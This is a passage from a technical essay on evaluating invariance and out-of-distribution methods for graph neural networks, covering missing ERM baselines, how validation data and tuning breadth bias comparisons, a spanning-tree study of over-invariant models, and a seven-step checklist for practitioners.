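The low GAT scores may partly reflect the reduced version of EERM that Wang and colleagues used to save memory and time. The benchmark also tests a different type of shift. EERM's original tests on Cora used planted features that depended on the label, whereas the benchmark keeps the original features and selects papers by degree or word count, so success with planted features is weak evidence that EERM can handle the benchmark's shifts.

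Gui and colleagues blame EERM's adversarial training, which they call difficult and in need of improvement. Its results on CBAS fit this explanation, since EERM trailed ERM by 23 points in one set of GCN experiments and 38 in the other. On current evidence, EERM can reduce reliance on certain planted features but cannot be relied on to improve accuracy on a new graph.

### A results table without ERM

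Zhang and Dai report high scores for SCL-GNN on versions of Cora and Pubmed with planted spurious features. They ran each method ten times and tested it on nodes from the training distribution (ID) and on two shifted sets. The table gives accuracy with a GCN. StableGNN and SRGNN are two other methods for handling distribution shifts.

| Method | Cora, ID | Cora, OOD 1 | Cora, OOD 2 | Pubmed, ID | Pubmed, OOD 1 | Pubmed, OOD 2 |
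|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableGNN | 84.1% | 77.3% | 73.6% | 71.9% | 67.1% | 65.7% |
| SRGNN | 91.6% | 80.3% | 76.3% | 90.9% | 82.5% | 79.3% |
| EERM | 88.6% | 83.5% | 81.1% | 82.8% | 77.2% | 74.4% |
| CaNet | 96.3% | 95.1% | 93.9% | 96.1% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| SCL-GNN | 97.1% | 95.6% | 95.0% | 97.2% | 94.2% | 91.6% |

The table has no row for ERM, so we can't tell how many points an ordinary GCN would have lost between the ID nodes and the second shifted set on Cora, where SCL-GNN lost only two. If the GCN had lost three, these data would contain hardly any shortcut to suppress. We can't use ERM scores from other papers instead, because the planted features differ and the choice of network alone can change ERM's score by many points.

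SCL-GNN leads CaNet by about one point or less on Cora, but by more than three on the two shifted Pubmed sets. On Cora, both models lost similar amounts of accuracy between the ID nodes and the second shifted set (2.1 points for SCL-GNN and 2.4 for CaNet), so most of SCL-GNN's lead there does not come from greater robustness.

The results on Arxiv and Products also don't include ERM. With a GCN, SCL-GNN scored 60.9% on the latest Arxiv papers and CaNet scored 56.1%. Zhang and Dai report improvements there of 5.77% with a GCN and 7.13% with a GAT, but their table shows gains of 4.8 points with both, which are relative gains of 8.5% and 8.7%.

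The comparison also depends on what data each method used. Zhang and Dai exclude test nodes from the fine-tuning data, but also write that the fine-tuning step uses unobserved OOD samples. If those samples include unlabelled nodes from the shifted environments, SCL-GNN used information about the shift that ERM would not normally use. A fair baseline would then be ERM adapted to the same unlabelled nodes by a standard method.

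### The validation environment sets the penalty

Nearly every invariance method has a penalty whose strength researchers choose by accuracy on validation data. The source of those data can determine the result. The table shows this for three candidate models in the two-environment citation example. The entries are risks, so lower is better.

| Source of the validation papers | ERM | V-REx, $\beta = 16$ | V-REx, $\beta = 1000$ | Model chosen |
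|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.92 | ERM |
| New environment with $\epsilon = 2$ | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.92 | V-REx, $\beta = 16$ |
| New environment with $\epsilon = 5$ | 2.19 | 1.29 | 0.97 | V-REx, $\beta = 1000$ |

If the model will be used where $\epsilon = 5$, validation on the training environments leads to a risk of 2.19. Validation on a milder shift leads to 1.29, and only validation on a shift of the same size finds the best of the three. The same objective can look useless or excellent depending on the choice of validation data, which papers often describe in only one line of an appendix.

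Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, studied this problem on images and introduced DomainBed for the purpose. They trained nine methods, including ERM, on seven datasets and compared three ways of choosing a model:

- the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training environments
- the highest average accuracy when each training environment in turn is left out of training and used for validation
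- the highest accuracy on images from the test environment, which they call an oracle and do not accept as a valid benchmark.

| Selection rule | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST | ERM, all datasets | IRM, all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Leave one environment out | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Test environment (oracle) | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

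On Colored MNIST, IRM matches ERM under the first rule and beats it by almost 12 points under the oracle. These results show that some setting of IRM works, but that a user without data from the test environment would probably not find it.

Leaving one environment out for validation requires more environments than many datasets have. Colored MNIST has three, so reserving one for testing and another for validation leaves only one for training, and IRM needs at least two to compare. A graph dataset with three or four environments has nearly the same problem.

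GOOD instead reserves a separate shifted environment for validation. The choice of validation data can matter more than the training objective. On the concept-shift version of Twitch, ERM scored 48.6% when Gui and colleagues chose its checkpoint on ID validation nodes and 57.3% when they chose it on OOD validation nodes. That gain of almost nine points is about three times GroupDRO's lead over ERM on the same test. But on the covariate-shift version of CBAS, OOD validation lowered ERM's score from 77.6% to 76.0%.

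An OOD validation set is legitimate if the user would have labelled data from another environment. But the user could also train on that data, so ERM trained on all the labelled data is a relevant baseline too.

### How widely each method is searched

A method with more settings to try has more chances to do well. Wang and colleagues tried four penalty strengths each for IRM and V-REx with the GAT. For CIA-LRA they listed four strengths and five distance limits, or 20 combinations. With the GCN they also chose how to normalise CIA-LRA's edge mask separately for different datasets.

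Suppose all of a method's settings are equally good and their validation scores differ only by random noise with a standard deviation of one point. The best of four settings will look about 1.0 point better than it is, and the best of 20 about 1.9 points better. A separate test set removes most of this inflation, though some will remain if the two sets share the same quirks. A wider search can also find a setting that really is better, so a comparison between methods then partly measures how much each one was tuned.

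ERM is usually tuned the least because it has no penalty to adjust. Gui and colleagues searched three to eight values for each OOD method, but within each dataset they fixed general settings such as depth, and also fixed the learning rate for every method except EERM. ERM should get the same number of trials as the OOD methods, with learning rate, depth and dropout varied.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did this for images. They tried 20 random settings of each method for each test environment and repeated the whole study three times with new settings, initial weights and data splits, training 45,900 networks in total. Under all three selection rules, no method beat ERM's average by more than one point. Their tuned ERM also beat the best previously published results on four standard datasets, partly because they used a larger network and stronger data augmentation. They conclude that a new method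 should include a rule for choosing its settings and be compared with a strong baseline, but not that invariance methods can't work.

### Models that ignore too much

A model can pass every test of invariance while giving too little weight to information it needs. In the linear citation example, suppose a rule gives the venue average a weight of 0.5 and the citation index no weight. Removing the index does not change the rule's predictions, and its risk is the same in every environment with the same spread of venue scores. But if a change of venues raises a paper's label by 2, the prediction rises by only 1.

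Average risk shows that this rule is flawed, because with $\overline{a^2} = 9$ its risk is 3.25 instead of 1. But a large network can be insensitive only to kinds of change that are rare in the test data, and its accuracy may then look normal.

In *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, Dong and Qin (2026) measured this error on a task where they could prove whether an edit changes the answer. The task is to find a graph's minimum spanning tree, the set of edges that connects all its nodes with the lowest total weight. The model labels each edge as inside or outside the tree.

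Take a triangle in which edge $a$–$b$ costs 2, $b$–$c$ costs 5 and $a$–$c$ costs 6. The tree consists of the two cheaper edges. Three kinds of edit are possible:

- Attach two new nodes, $d$ and $e$, through the single edge $a$–$d$. No cycle runs through both old and new nodes, so the labels of the original edges can't change. Invariance training uses edits of this kind.
- Attach the same nodes through two edges, with $a$–$d$ costing 1, $d$–$e$ costing 4 and $e$–$c$ costing 3. The new edges close a cycle in which $b$–$c$ is the most expensive edge, so $b$–$c$ leaves the tree.
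- Attach nothing, but lower the cost of $a$–$c$ from 6 to 1. It enters the tree and $b$–$c$ leaves.

Dong and Qin trained graph transformers, networks in which every node can exchange information with every other, on graphs of 16 nodes. They compared ERM with several objectives that reward stable predictions after a single-edge attachment. In the table, "false changes" are cases where a single-edge attachment altered a prediction on an original edge. The next two columns show how often the prediction for an edge changed when its correct label had changed. Accuracy is an F1 score on unedited graphs.

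| Training | False changes | Response to two-edge attachment | Response to changed cost | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.91% | 97.6% | 99.5% | 0.998 |
| Attached graphs added to the training data | 0.94% | 76.9% | 99.6% | 0.999 |
| The same, plus a strong penalty on changed predictions | 0.56% | 68.9% | 99.5% | 0.999 |
| Strong penalty only | 0.52% | 66.0% | 99.5% | 0.998 |

The invariance training worked in that it made false changes rarer. But the models also began to ignore attachments that did matter, and missed about a third of them after training with a strong penalty. This problem did not show up in accuracy on the unedited graphs or in the response to changed costs. It showed up only in a control that attached new nodes, as the training edits had done.

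If changed costs had been the only control, the training would have appeared to work. Among correctly solved graphs, the share on which a model both ignored the harmless attachment and handled the changed cost correctly rose from 97.0% to 98.9%.

This trade-off is avoidable on this task. Dong and Qin also ran the ERM-trained transformer separately on each block of the graph, where a block is a part that stays connected after the removal of any one node. This eliminated all the false changes and left the response to two-edge attachments at 98.1%. It works because a graph's spanning tree is made up of the spanning trees of its blocks. Labels in a citation network can't be split up this way.

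A message-passing network did worse than the transformer. With a strong penalty, its false changes fell only from 8.3% to 7.3%, while its response to two-edge attachments fell from 82.5% to 64.4%.

These experiments did not test IRM, V-REx or CIA, and finding a spanning tree is very different from classifying papers. But class-conditional alignment can cause a similar loss. On the four-class data, CIA removed nearly all the variation in invariant features. The planted versions of Cora and Photo allow a comparable control for node classification. An experimenter can edit the original features or edges, recompute the labels with the random GNN that made them, and keep the edits that change a label. A good model's predictions should also change in response to these edits.

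For EERM, the matching control would add and delete edges, because EERM's generators do. EERM keeps the original labels after these edits, but in the planted data some of the edits would change the label that the random GNN computes. Training on those edited graphs could make the network ignore edges that affect the label.

### A procedure for practitioners

The steps below start with the checks that take the least effort. Each step includes a result that would count against the method.

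1. Write down which features might be spurious and what kind of change the model will face. Reserve one environment for the final test and, if there are enough, another for validation. Then run the diversity check on the training environments. If the suspected features relate to the label in the same way in all of them, collect more varied data before trying a penalty that compares environments.

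2. Tune ERM properly. Try at least two types of network, several depths and several learning rates, and record both ID and OOD validation accuracy. If ERM loses almost no accuracy on the shifted nodes, there may be no shortcut worth removing. If a shallower network closes most of the gap, the new objective has to beat that network.

3. Train the invariance method with the same network, number of trials and validation data. Look at the penalty strength that validation selects. If it is the weakest value on the list, the data are favouring ordinary training, and any improvement probably has another source.

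4. Run the chosen ERM model and the chosen invariant model at least ten times each on the test environment, and compare them node by node as well as on average. A gap smaller than about twice its standard error is weak evidence, as is an average gain that comes from one small dataset. If ID accuracy rises as much as OOD accuracy, the method has probably made the network better in general.

5. Run the removal test on both models, with an equally large block of other features as a control. The invariant model should lose less accuracy than ERM when the suspected features are missing. If it loses as much, the objective has not reduced its reliance on them. If it also loses much less from the control block, it may just tolerate missing inputs better.

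6. Make some edits that should change the answer, in the same form as the changes that training tells the model to ignore. A method that aligns papers from different years, for instance, needs test papers whose year and sub-area both differ. If the invariant model responds less often than ERM, some of its stability comes from ignoring useful information.

7. Plant a spurious feature in the same graph at several strengths, including zero, and repeat the comparison. Test accuracy should fall more slowly than ERM's as the planted correlation gets stronger. If the two fall together, the method does not suppress shortcuts of this kind on this graph. A large loss at zero strength is the price of using the method when there is no shortcut, and the user has to decide whether the protection is worth it.
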